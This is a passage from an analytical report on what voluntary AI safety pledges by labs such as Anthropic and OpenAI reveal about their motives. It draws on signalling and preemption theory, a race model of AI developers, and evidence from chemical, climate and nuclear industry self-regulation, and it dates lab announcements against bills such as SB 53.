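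A lab can make its pledge informative again by promising more. If a pledge twice as demanding costs the committed lab 4 and the indifferent lab 16, while the reward stays at 5 in reputation and 4 in averted legal costs, only the committed lab gains. An observer judging a lab's priorities should therefore focus on the part of a pledge that goes beyond what was needed to avert the legal costs.

### Two labs' signals in 2023

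CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this reasoning to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines a costly signal slightly differently from Spence, as a statement or action whose sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for failing to follow through.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of cost:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
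- **Sunk costs** are built in from the start, such as the cost of a testing facility.
- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future, such as the cost of continuing verification.
- **Reducible costs** fall due at once, but the sender can offset them over time. One example is investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added the last two mechanisms to the existing theory and tested all four in experiments. Each could make a signal more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low.

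*Decoding Intentions* compared two decisions by AI labs. Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. The paper classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost and concluded that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. OpenAI published a "system card" describing the risks of its GPT-4 model. Researchers received the card well, but the paper judged it less successful as a signal because OpenAI's other actions overshadowed it. The release of ChatGPT four months earlier had led competitors to speed up or bypass their safety reviews, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products out faster.

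Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reports Toner's claim that the paper's favourable treatment of Anthropic enraged Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If so, labs care about the reputations these signals earn them.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A lab that delayed a model because it was short of computing power would lose the same revenue as one that delayed it for safety. An observer needs to check whether the lab could have released the model profitably before treating lost revenue as evidence of commitment.

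The legal situation at the time also matters. When Anthropic held back Claude, few laws dealt with the most capable models, so legal pressure is an unlikely explanation. Its restriction of the Mythos model in April 2026 is harder to interpret. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model but gave access only to selected technology partners, so they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic again gave up sales, and this decision may have cost it much more than the first. But SB 53 was by then in force, and a major attack using the model could have brought lawsuits and stricter rules, so the company also had more legal trouble to avoid.

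For some purposes the motive doesn't matter, because a voluntary pause and a forced one could prevent the same accident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Toner argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

### Inviting a law that burdens rivals

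A company may also exceed the current law because it wants a stricter one. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, modelled two firms that can use either a dirty technology or a cleaner but more expensive one. One firm can use the clean technology more cheaply, perhaps because it owns the relevant patents. The government wants to require the clean technology only if it is cheap enough, but only the firms know its cost. At first the government expects the cost to be too high, so it doesn't regulate.

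The efficient firm can change the government's mind by adopting the clean technology early. The firm usually loses money at first, because its rival is still using the dirty one. But if the government concludes that the clean technology is affordable and requires it, the rival's costs rise by more and the efficient firm gains market share.

In one numerical example, the clean technology costs the efficient firm nothing extra if costs are low, and an eighth of the most any buyer would pay for the product if costs are high. In both cases, the rival's extra cost is higher by a quarter of that maximum price. If costs are low, a mandate raises the efficient firm's profit by 56% and cuts its rival's by 75%.

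If the clean technology is expensive, the efficient firm loses 44% of its profit while it alone uses it, but a mandate would then raise its profit to 27% above the original level. The firm has a reason to bluff, by adopting early as if the technology were cheap, if it values profits after the mandate more than 1.65 times as much as profits before. The government can't tell whether early adoption is a bluff, so it may impose a rule that does more harm than good.

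The efficient firm can't persuade the government just by announcing that the clean technology is cheap, because it would gain from a mandate and make the same announcement even if the technology were expensive. Similarly, a lab's endorsement of an audit bill is weak evidence that audits are affordable. The evidence is stronger if the lab has already paid for several audits.

Denicolò suggests the oil company Arco as a real case. Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to base its 1996 standards on it, while the industry association strongly opposed the new rules. The industry became more concentrated after the rules took effect. The chemical company DuPont, which had patents on substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals, likewise broke with other producers and lobbied for tighter limits.

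A company can profit from a law and still be right to support it. When the efficient firm's signal is truthful, the government regulates because the public gains, and the firm profits as well. An observer can also look at which rivals the law would burden. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so a lab that wanted to hold back small competitors would have reason to push for a lower revenue threshold.

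### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an AI race in which pairs of developers compete for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer saves that cost and advances at a higher speed *s*, but has a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster.

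If both developers are unsafe, they reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. When the prize is large enough to outweigh the other costs and benefits, both do better by being safe if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

However, an unsafe developer reaches the prize before a safe one, so developers are tempted to cut corners even when the risk is higher than this. Safe behaviour spreads without any enforcement only if

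*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, developers cut corners even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. Below 33%, fast development is better for everyone in the model, so punishing every unsafe developer would suppress useful innovation.

Han and colleagues instead let developers agree in advance to be safe. An agreement takes effect only if both sides join, and a developer that joins and then cheats can be slowed down as a punishment. A developer that refuses to join can take risks openly without penalty. The researchers calculated which strategies would spread if developers tended to copy the successful ones. When the risk was low, developers that openly took risks did best. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers that joined, kept their promise and punished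 cheats did best. At higher risks, most developers were safe without joining.

Cheats could survive when punishing them was inefficient, for instance when it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Results were similar when an outside institution punished cheats, but a smaller penalty worked less well in the middle range.

SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their own frameworks works in a similar way, but the penalties in the model are much harsher than California's fines, which would hardly slow a large developer. In the model's main examples, the speed of a developer that cheats falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer.

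In the model, developers face no penalty for refusing to join a pledge, so those that intend to take risks can honestly say so. If a legal threat puts those that refuse at a disadvantage, more risk-takers will join, and joining will reveal less about a developer's intentions. The successful developers that punish cheats act safely only when the other side joins, so a lab that makes its pledge conditional on its rivals' behaviour may be sincere.

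### What each motive predicts

An outsider can compare a company's conduct with what each motive would lead it to do. The final row describes a lab that would act even with no legal or commercial reward.

| Motive | Timing | Strictness | Lobbying | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a law | While the law's supporters are still deciding whether to fight for it | Usually below the expected law, and just enough to satisfy its supporters | Opposes the law and cites the pledge as a reason | Fades once the threat has gone, unless reversal is expensive |
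| Prepare for a law | Once the law looks likely, or between its passage and its start date | Close to the text of the law | Seeks changes to details and dates | Lasts while the law is in force or still expected |
| Burden rivals | Before the law, while legislators doubt that it is affordable | Above current law, at a level the company can meet more cheaply than its rivals | Supports a law based on its own practice | Ends if the law clearly won't pass |
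| Gain a reputation | When customers, staff or the press are paying attention | High on whatever outsiders can easily see | No clear prediction | Lasts while the audience cares and can check |
| Reduce risk for its own sake | When new models or evidence change the risk | Highest where the danger is greatest, even if no bill covers it | Supports effective rules, including ones that are costly to itself | Continues after a bill fails, as far as the company can afford it |

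Timing alone is weak evidence of motive, because a company might make a pledge shortly before a vote for several reasons. The bill's fate can also mislead. If a strict law follows a pledge, the company may have encouraged the law or may have tried and failed to prevent it. Lobbying is more useful evidence, since a company trying to prevent a law has reason to lobby against it, while one trying to burden its rivals has reason to lobby for it. A company can also have several motives at once, and its executives may support a pledge for different reasons.

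Some of the models' assumptions fit AI labs badly. The preemption model assumes that all firms are identical, so none can gain by lobbying for rules that hurt the others more. AI labs have different costs and have already split over legislation, as when Anthropic disagreed with its competitors over the Massachusetts audit proposal. One lab's pledge may therefore do little to stop a bill aimed at the whole industry. Labs also face several legislatures, and a pledge that satisfies campaigners in one state may not satisfy those in another.

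The preemption model also assumes that voluntary measures are binding, for example because a firm has built them into its factories. Maxwell and colleagues note that a measure has no strategic effect if the firm can reverse it. AI labs can usually revise their pledges, and commercial pressure gives them reasons to do so. Hetzner quotes an article by Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director. They argued that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

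If campaigners trust a pledge that the company can reverse, the public can lose heavily. In the first preemption example, suppose the firm volunteers 6 units, waits until the campaign has disbanded and then drops them all. The public is left with nothing instead of the 60 it would have had under the law, and it has to find another 40 to start a new campaign. Campaigners deciding whether to accept a lab's offer should therefore ask how hard it would be for the lab to withdraw. A contract that commits the lab to paying outside evaluators for several years is harder to abandon than a promise to consider hiring them.

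## Evidence from industries with a longer record

Each motive for volunteering predicts different conduct, but AI has too few companies and too short a history to test those predictions statistically. Older industries have longer records, but isolating the effect of a legal threat also requires cases where the threat differs and little else does, such as when one country's government proposes a rule and others don't. A few studies come close to this.

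### Toxic chemicals and the threat of state law

Maxwell and colleagues tested their preemption model on 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not yet limit. Releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. If companies made the cuts because they feared regulation, releases should have been lower in states where regulation was more likely. Nobody can observe that likelihood directly, so the researchers used a proxy, the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents. A state with many members has voters who care about pollution and organisations ready to campaign.

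They compared each state's membership with its releases relative to the output of its main polluting industries. A simple comparison could mislead because pollution may itself affect membership. Dirty air might prompt people to join, or keen environmentalists might move to cleaner states. So the researchers first predicted each state's membership from traits such as education, population and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote, which together explained nearly three-quarters of the variation. They then compared releases with predicted rather than actual membership, to leave out whatever part of membership pollution had caused.

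Each extra member per thousand residents was associated with a release ratio about 5% below the average. The result is statistically significant, but only narrowly. It also depends on the assumption that education and voting affect pollution only through membership, which is doubtful. States with many graduates may have factories that make cleaner products. Membership could also reflect pressure from customers, employees and neighbours, who can influence a company even when no law is expected.

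States with more members also cut their release ratios more between 1987 and 1992, as did states that started out dirtier. In Montana the ratio didn't fall at all. The study helps to explain why some states were cleaner and improved faster than others, but much of the nationwide fall needs another explanation. With membership and the other factors held constant, the average yearly drop in the ratio was still as large as the difference associated with 1.8 extra members per thousand residents.

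A 1986 federal law required factories to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite a study by Hamilton, who found that the stock value of reporting firms fell by $4.1 million on the day the figures came out. Konar and Cohen found that the firms whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

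Maxwell and colleagues count disclosure as part of the legal threat, since free data makes it easier for campaigners to organise. But managers can also cut releases simply to avoid bad publicity. There are no figures from before 1987, so the researchers couldn't compare releases with and without disclosure. Either way, a law that required only reporting probably caused some of these "voluntary" cuts. The same caution applies to an AI lab that improves its testing after SB 53 makes it publish summaries of its risk assessments. No law requires the better tests, but the lab might not have run them if it could have kept the results private.

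The EPA also ran a voluntary programme for the same 17 chemicals. In 1991 it invited companies to cut releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, and offered them good publicity and some technical help. Companies that ignored the invitation faced no penalty. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme may have signalled a growing threat of federal regulation.

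Thomas Lyon, who wrote the paper with two others, later gave a less encouraging account of such programmes in the magazine Regulation (2003). He argued that American agencies tend to create voluntary programmes when political resistance has made a binding rule unlikely. In 1993, for instance, the Clinton administration proposed taxes on energy, dropped them by June and turned to subsidies and voluntary schemes. If industry expects a lenient programme to follow a defeated bill, it has more reason to fight the bill. On this view, a government's invitation to volunteer may mean that the legal threat is weak.

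Companies might also have cut pollution because it saved them money. Lenox, a business scholar who studied the chemical industry's self-regulation, attributed the industry's long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lyon thought savings played only a modest part. The Natural Resources Defense Council helped Dow Chemical find changes at one Michigan plant that cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. It then offered similar projects to 65 other firms, and none accepted. Those firms may have doubted the savings or not wanted environmentalists inspecting their plants, but their refusal suggests that companies don't automatically adopt precautions that pay for themselves.

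### A climate rule that never took effect

A cleaner test came from the Clean Power Plan, the EPA's limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. The agency proposed the plan in June 2014 and finalized it in August 2015, but court challenges and a change of administration kept it from ever taking effect. Any company that responded to it was therefore responding to a law it expected.

Lily Hsueh, a policy scholar at Arizona State University, studied companies in the Fortune Global 500 from 2011 to 2015 and describes the study in The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action*. Many of the companies report their emissions and climate plans to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme that scores each report out of 100. American and foreign companies had about the same average score until 2013, but the American average rose above the foreign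 one in 2014.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, using invented figures, that American companies' average score rises from 70 to 85 over the period while foreign companies' rises from 70 to 79. The method treats the foreign rise of 9 points as what would have happened anyway, through better reporting or growing public concern, and attributes only the remaining 6 points to whatever was special about the United States. Because companies choose whether to report, Hsueh modelled that choice first and the quality of the reports second. After the EPA's proposal, American companies became more likely than foreign ones to take part.

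The comparison is weak because it can't separate the plan's effect from that of the Obama administration's other climate initiatives at the time. Most Global 500 companies also don't run power stations, so if the plan influenced them, it did so mainly as a sign of rules to come. The scores also measure disclosure, which a company can improve without cutting emissions.

Hsueh also compared companies that had an executive in charge of climate change with companies that didn't. After the proposal, American companies with such an executive were about twice as likely to take part. Among companies that reported, those with such an executive scored about 14 points higher, but they had about 5 of those points regardless of the plan. The other 9 or so appeared after 2014 regardless of a company's home country, so a worldwide cause, such as preparations for the Paris climate conference of December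 2015, could explain part of them.

Still, the pattern makes sense, because a company that already employs specialists can respond to a legal threat quickly and at low cost. Similarly, an AI lab with a large safety team can adopt a coming requirement early for much less than a rival that has to hire people first. Early adoption is therefore weaker evidence of that lab's priorities than it would be of the rival's. If the lab built the team out of concern about risk, that earlier decision deserves separate credit.

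### What investors rewarded

The Chicago Climate Exchange shows how a voluntary scheme fared as the prospects of a law rose and then collapsed. From 2003, its members, including DuPont and Ford, agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions and traded allowances. No law required them to join, but membership was a contract that legally bound them to those limits.

Will Gans and Beat Hintermann studied the profits and share prices of the listed companies that joined. According to Pacific Standard's *Companies Learn the Value of Being a Step Ahead of the Law*, they found that membership benefited companies financially, most strongly while regulation still looked possible. Gans described joining as a "regulatory hedge". Members expected Congress to limit carbon emissions soon, and they wanted practice at measuring, pricing and trading them.

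The membership fits that explanation. The largest numbers of listed members came from the utility, paper and petrochemical industries, which had more to fear from a carbon law and less to gain from reputation than companies that sold to the public. Investors tended to reward companies that sold to the public, which could gain a green reputation cheaply.

In 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have set up a national carbon market. The bill failed in the Senate in 2010, and the voluntary Chicago Climate Exchange largely shut down. A surplus of allowances also contributed. Members had cut their emissions by more than the rules required from the start, and the weak economy reduced emissions further, so the price of allowances fell towards zero. Even so, the members behaved as the theory predicts companies will when they are preparing for a law, and the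 exchange didn't last long once a law became unlikely.

A rise in a company's share price when it joins shows only that investors expected membership to be profitable. Its executives may have joined for other reasons. Still, the study suggests that an expensive promise can raise a company's value when investors expect a law, so the expense alone doesn't prove sincerity.

Some companies that acted early also wanted the law to reward them for it. Alcoa, an aluminium producer, had cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 22.5% below their 1990 level and testified in favour of mandatory limits. Lyon recounts in Regulation that Alcoa's energy president told a conference in 2003 that any law handing out emissions permits should take past cuts into account. The Bush administration had promised such credit if limits became mandatory. Lyon objected that companies would exaggerate what they would otherwise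 have emitted and claim credit for cuts they would have made anyway, which is the additionality problem again.

### A code of conduct without penalties

All these studies are about why companies volunteer. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is better evidence of what happens afterwards. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public confidence in the whole industry sank. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Lyon treats the programme as an attempt to forestall regulation, and quotes a former president of the association who called it the industry's "franchise to operate".

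Members had to adopt six codes containing more than a hundred management practices, but the codes set no results for them to achieve. For example, a company had to work continuously on reducing waste, but it set its own target and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association didn't require outside checks. By 2000 it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

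King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, measured whether members became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. They used federal toxic release figures from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they gave more weight to those of the 246 chemicals for which smaller accidental spills must be reported. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release each year and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

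The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than other companies of their size and type. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members.

That last result, the effect of membership, was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, to remove lasting differences between companies. This test can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their releases more fully, which would make them look dirtier. The programme didn't visibly speed up its members' progress, but the evidence is too weak to say that it slowed them down.

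Emissions fell by almost half across the industry over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts. An observer who looked only at members would have credited the programme with their progress, even though non-members were improving faster. Non-members' progress sped up after 1990, while members' continued at its old pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have directed public attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders.

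The nuclear power industry did better with a similar arrangement. Joseph Rees studied its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that the institute had fewer members, that regulation limited competition among them, and that it had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people with enough information to judge a company and no stake in protecting it.

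King later argued more generally, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The chemical industry moved in that direction. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

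Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see when they kept promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. Close inspection after a promise is therefore a good sign, but it may be a bad sign if the promise was made under threat. An outsider judging an AI lab's pledge should ask what pressure the lab was under when it made the pledge and, separately, who will check it in a year's time.

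### DuPont and the end of CFCs

DuPont's promise to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is often cited as an example of corporate leadership, but its timeline shows why the case is hard to interpret. The company developed these chemicals, used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, in the 1930s. By the 1970s its patents had long expired and CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, though DuPont was still the world's largest producer. From 1974 onwards, scientists found growing evidence that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by 1999.

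Strong new evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, and DuPont then volunteered to end its CFC production by 1999. In June 1990 governments amended the treaty to phase out CFCs by 2000. DuPont had a substantial lead in developing substitutes, so it gained more than any other company. *Regulation* describes the result as a shift from a low-margin commodity to a growing market with healthy profits.

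How far DuPont's promise exceeded the legal minimum depends on the date of the comparison. In 1988 the treaty required a 50% cut by 1999 and DuPont promised 100%, which was 50 percentage points more. Suppose an informed observer at the time saw a 60% chance that governments would move to a full phase-out by the same date. The expected minimum was then a cut of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80%, and DuPont's promise exceeded it by 20 points. Compared with the amended treaty, the promise had only a year's lead time. But many people credited the promise with bringing about the amendment, so judging DuPont by the later treaty would penalise the company for its success.

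In 1988, scientific evidence, a tightening treaty and a market for substitutes all gave DuPont reason to promise to stop making CFCs. We can't tell from the promise alone whether the company was alarmed by the science, preparing for a law or hoping to burden its rivals. The timing is a little more informative, because DuPont made the promise fourteen years after the first evidence and only after governments had agreed to halve production. This counts against the view that concern about the ozone layer was enough by itself. But the evidence was much weaker in 1974, and DuPont may have been waiting for better evidence rather than ignoring it.

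DuPont's motive mattered less to the public interest. Lyon judged that the environmental benefit of ending CFCs probably outweighed any loss of competition. The case would be better evidence of DuPont's priorities if the company had made the promise when someone else owned the substitutes.

### How audiences respond to modest promises

Voluntary action can forestall a law only if it changes the minds of people who would otherwise demand one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), using experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again.

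In the programmes, companies promised containers with either 70% recycled content (the demanding version) or 30% (the modest version), and either every company in the industry took part or only half did. Modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the effect was stronger when every company joined.

In simulations based on the experiments, Malhotra (2019) found that the side that wanted regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when there was no voluntary programme. A modest programme with every company taking part cut that to 16%, and a demanding one cut it to 4%. Most of the effect therefore came from full participation, so an industry could win over much of its audience by getting every company to sign up to something easy.

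A stylised calculation shows what this could cost the public. Suppose the strict law would provide 100 units of protection, the demanding programme 70 and the modest one 30, and that the voluntary programme stays in place whenever the law fails. (The units are invented, since recycled content and a packaging ban have no common scale.)

| Voluntary programme, joined by every company | Chance that supporters of the law prevail | Protection if they fail | Expected protection |
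|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 0 | 68 |
| Modest | 16% | 30 | 41 |
| Demanding | 4% | 70 | 71 |

The modest programme is better than no rules, but it leaves the public worse off than if the companies had done nothing. It would have to provide about 62 units to break even at a 16% chance of a law. The demanding programme leaves the public slightly better off than doing nothing would, even though it almost eliminates the chance of a law.

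These results don't fit well with the preemption model, in which the public accepts a voluntary offer only if it's worth at least as much as a campaign for the law. People in the experiments reacted more to how many companies had joined than to what the companies had promised. If real legislators behave the same way, an industry can preempt a law by promising much less than the model would require.

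The effect may well be weaker outside a survey. Respondents read a short description and immediately answered the same question again, with no campaigner to tell them that 30% was a poor offer. Legislators hear from both sides and often have months to decide. The percentages also come from simulated political contests, not real votes. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and it held among officials and activists, who know more about such matters than most voters. An outsider judging a joint promise, such as the White House pledge of September 2026, should therefore look at what it requires before giving weight to who signed it.

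### What carries over to AI

The most obvious difference is the number of companies. Hsueh drew on the 500 largest companies in the world and King and Lenox on about 1,500 firms, while METR counted only twelve AI companies with a published safety framework in 2025. In a group that small, one company's change of policy can shift any average, so nobody will be able to repeat these statistical studies on frontier developers.

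Companies may also behave differently when an industry has few of them. They can agree on a joint promise more easily, and the experiments suggest that a promise from the whole industry weakens demand for a law the most. Self-regulation worked for the nuclear operators, who were also few, but their regulator could shut plants down. The evidence is mixed, though. Maxwell and colleagues cite work by Arora and Cason, who found that companies were more likely to join voluntary pollution cuts in industries that weren't dominated by a few large firms.

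AI also has no measure equivalent to pounds of toxic chemicals. Even that measure was open to dispute. King and Lenox's toxicity weights had correlations of only 0.43 and 0.13 with two alternatives, although switching to the least similar set didn't change their findings. They left accidents out of their measure because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company's performance. The catastrophes that AI laws address are rarer still, and a lab could take reckless risks for years without causing one.

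Outsiders can only count precautions, such as audits, evaluators and days of testing. Responsible Care also listed precautions, and its members could follow it without becoming cleaner any faster than other companies. So a lab's promise to run a test is worth more if outsiders can see the results, and still more if a bad result obliges the lab to act. A promise to have "robust processes" lets the lab set its own standard, just as the chemical industry's promise to keep reducing waste let each company choose the amount.

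AI labs are harder to compare over time because their models change so quickly. King and Lenox could follow the same factories for ten years, but an AI lab may replace its leading model several times between the introduction of a bill and the date it takes effect. If the lab tests its models more thoroughly at the end of that period, it may be because of the law or because the newer models are more dangerous.

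Hsueh's comparison still works within a single company. American state laws largely ignore models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable they are. If a lab publishes a full risk assessment for each model above that threshold and nothing for an equally capable model below it, the law is the most likely explanation. If the lab treats both alike, the law can't be the whole explanation, at least while no legislature is close to lowering the threshold. Both models share the same executives, safety staff and public reputation, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies. An outsider would first have to discount anything European law requires for the smaller model and check that the two models are similarly capable.

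## The timing of announcements against the legislative calendar

Outsiders can usually find out when a lab announced something, but they rarely know enough about its smaller models to compare them with its larger ones. If a lab adopted a practice before any legislator proposed to require it, the lab wasn't complying early with a particular bill. Early compliance is the obvious explanation if the lab adopted the practice a week after the governor signed the bill, but most real cases are less clear than these two.

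### Which dates to collect

For each announcement, an observer should record when the company made it and when the promised practice started. The observer should then find the nearest law that requires the same practice and note when legislators introduced it, when they passed it and when it became binding. The observer should also record incidents and competitors' announcements from the surrounding weeks.

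Lead time runs from the start of the practice to the date the law becomes binding. Suppose a legislator introduces a bill on 1 February that would require outside testing. On 1 March a lab announces that it will hire outside testers, who start work on 1 June. The governor signs the bill on 1 October, and it takes effect on 1 January. The lab's lead time is seven months, counted from when testing began in June rather than from the announcement in March. Because the lab announced its plan a month after the bill was introduced, the bill may be the reason for all seven months.

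Because companies act on what they expect, the date when legislators first took a serious interest matters more than the date of enactment. The testing bill might have had a 5% chance of becoming law before anyone introduced it, 30% in February and 80% once one chamber had passed it. By the time the governor signs, companies have little left to anticipate. In Hsueh's climate study, American companies pulled ahead when the EPA proposed its power plant rule, a year before it finalized the rule.

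"Serious" needs a definition, because almost any rule has had someone speak in favour of it. One workable test is to count a proposal as serious from the date a legislator or government body first published a text containing the duty. The text may have little chance of passing, but the observer can allow for that when estimating the expected floor.

A lab's nearest deadline may come from the White House rather than a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's task force on superintelligence told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Illinois won't require audits until 2028. A lab that hired its first auditor in early December 2026 was therefore almost 13 months ahead of the Illinois requirement but less than a month ahead of the White House deadline.

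### Announcements from 2023 to 2026

The lead times in this table end on 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began five months earlier, so each lead time is five months shorter for anyone who considers those duties equivalent.

| Date | Announcement | Lead time | Legislative interest at the time | Other events nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments by seven companies | 29 months | EU revising its AI Act to cover generative models | Four of the seven launch an industry forum five days later |
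| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 27 months | California's SB 294, in the news by 14 September | UK AI Safety Summit in November |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 24 months | President Biden's executive order of October | Anthropic's policy three months earlier |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 19 months | California's SB 1047, introduced 7 February | Seoul summit the same month |
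| May 2024 | Seoul commitments by sixteen companies | 19 months | SB 1047; EU about to adopt its AI Act | Google DeepMind's framework |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | 3 months at most | SB 53, signed 29 September 2025 | Other large developers face the same deadline |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI capability | None yet | Three federal proposals by 4 December | Elections on 3 November |
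| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Not measurable | The same three proposals | OpenAI's proposal four days earlier |

The lead times shrink down the table because the announcements get later while SB 53's start date stays the same. The column on legislative interest is more useful. JD Supra dates the introduction of SB 1047 in California's legislature to 7 February 2024, more than three months before the sixteen companies made their pledge in Seoul. That bill would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. So the companies' 19-month lead over SB 53 began while the legislature was considering a stricter bill.

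The host of a joint announcement usually chooses the date. CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The publication date therefore shows when the governments met, but is weak evidence of when each company decided to write a framework.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has the shortest lead time in the table. Anthropic published it in the 94 days between the signing of SB 53 and the law taking effect, and described it as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other rules. But Anthropic also said that much of the content had developed from practices it had followed since 2023. An observer can date the two parts separately. Anything carried over from the 2023 policy has a longer lead time, while anything new in the framework came at most 94 days before the law took effect.

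Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go beyond the law. This helps outsiders see which promises the company regards as voluntary, but may also make those promises harder for California to enforce.

The Dumfries House Principles have no lead time because they don't commit anyone to a practice with a start date. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), they grew out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September 2026 and the confidential discussions that followed. Participants included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Constantin (2026) counts ten principles in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. They call for prudence at the frontier, a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens,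 and human responsibility for the most consequential decisions.

The foundation that facilitated the talks says the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Work on them began well before the American elections, so although their publication a month after the vote looks like a response to a new legal threat, the timing counts neither for nor against the companies. To earn credit, a company would have to turn a principle into a commitment with a start date, such as a rule that, from a given day, a named executive must approve each release.

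### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) announced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and put it into effect the same day. SB 53 became binding 835 days later. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill only in early 2025, so Anthropic can't have been preparing for it. The policy also came 141 days before SB 1047 was introduced.

An earlier bill by Senator Scott Wiener, SB 294, complicates the case. BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (2023) covered it five days before Anthropic's announcement. According to a press release from his office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the bill would have required labs to "practice responsible scaling". They would have had to test their most advanced models rigorously and tell the state how they planned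 to respond to any safety risks.

A policy like Anthropic's takes more than five days to write, so news of SB 294 almost certainly didn't prompt it. The shared phrase suggests that the senator's staff and the company were drawing on the same ideas, which METR was also promoting that year. Anthropic may have known about the bill before the public did, but it would have had little reason to expect a binding duty soon, because SB 294 only stated an intention to legislate and never advanced.

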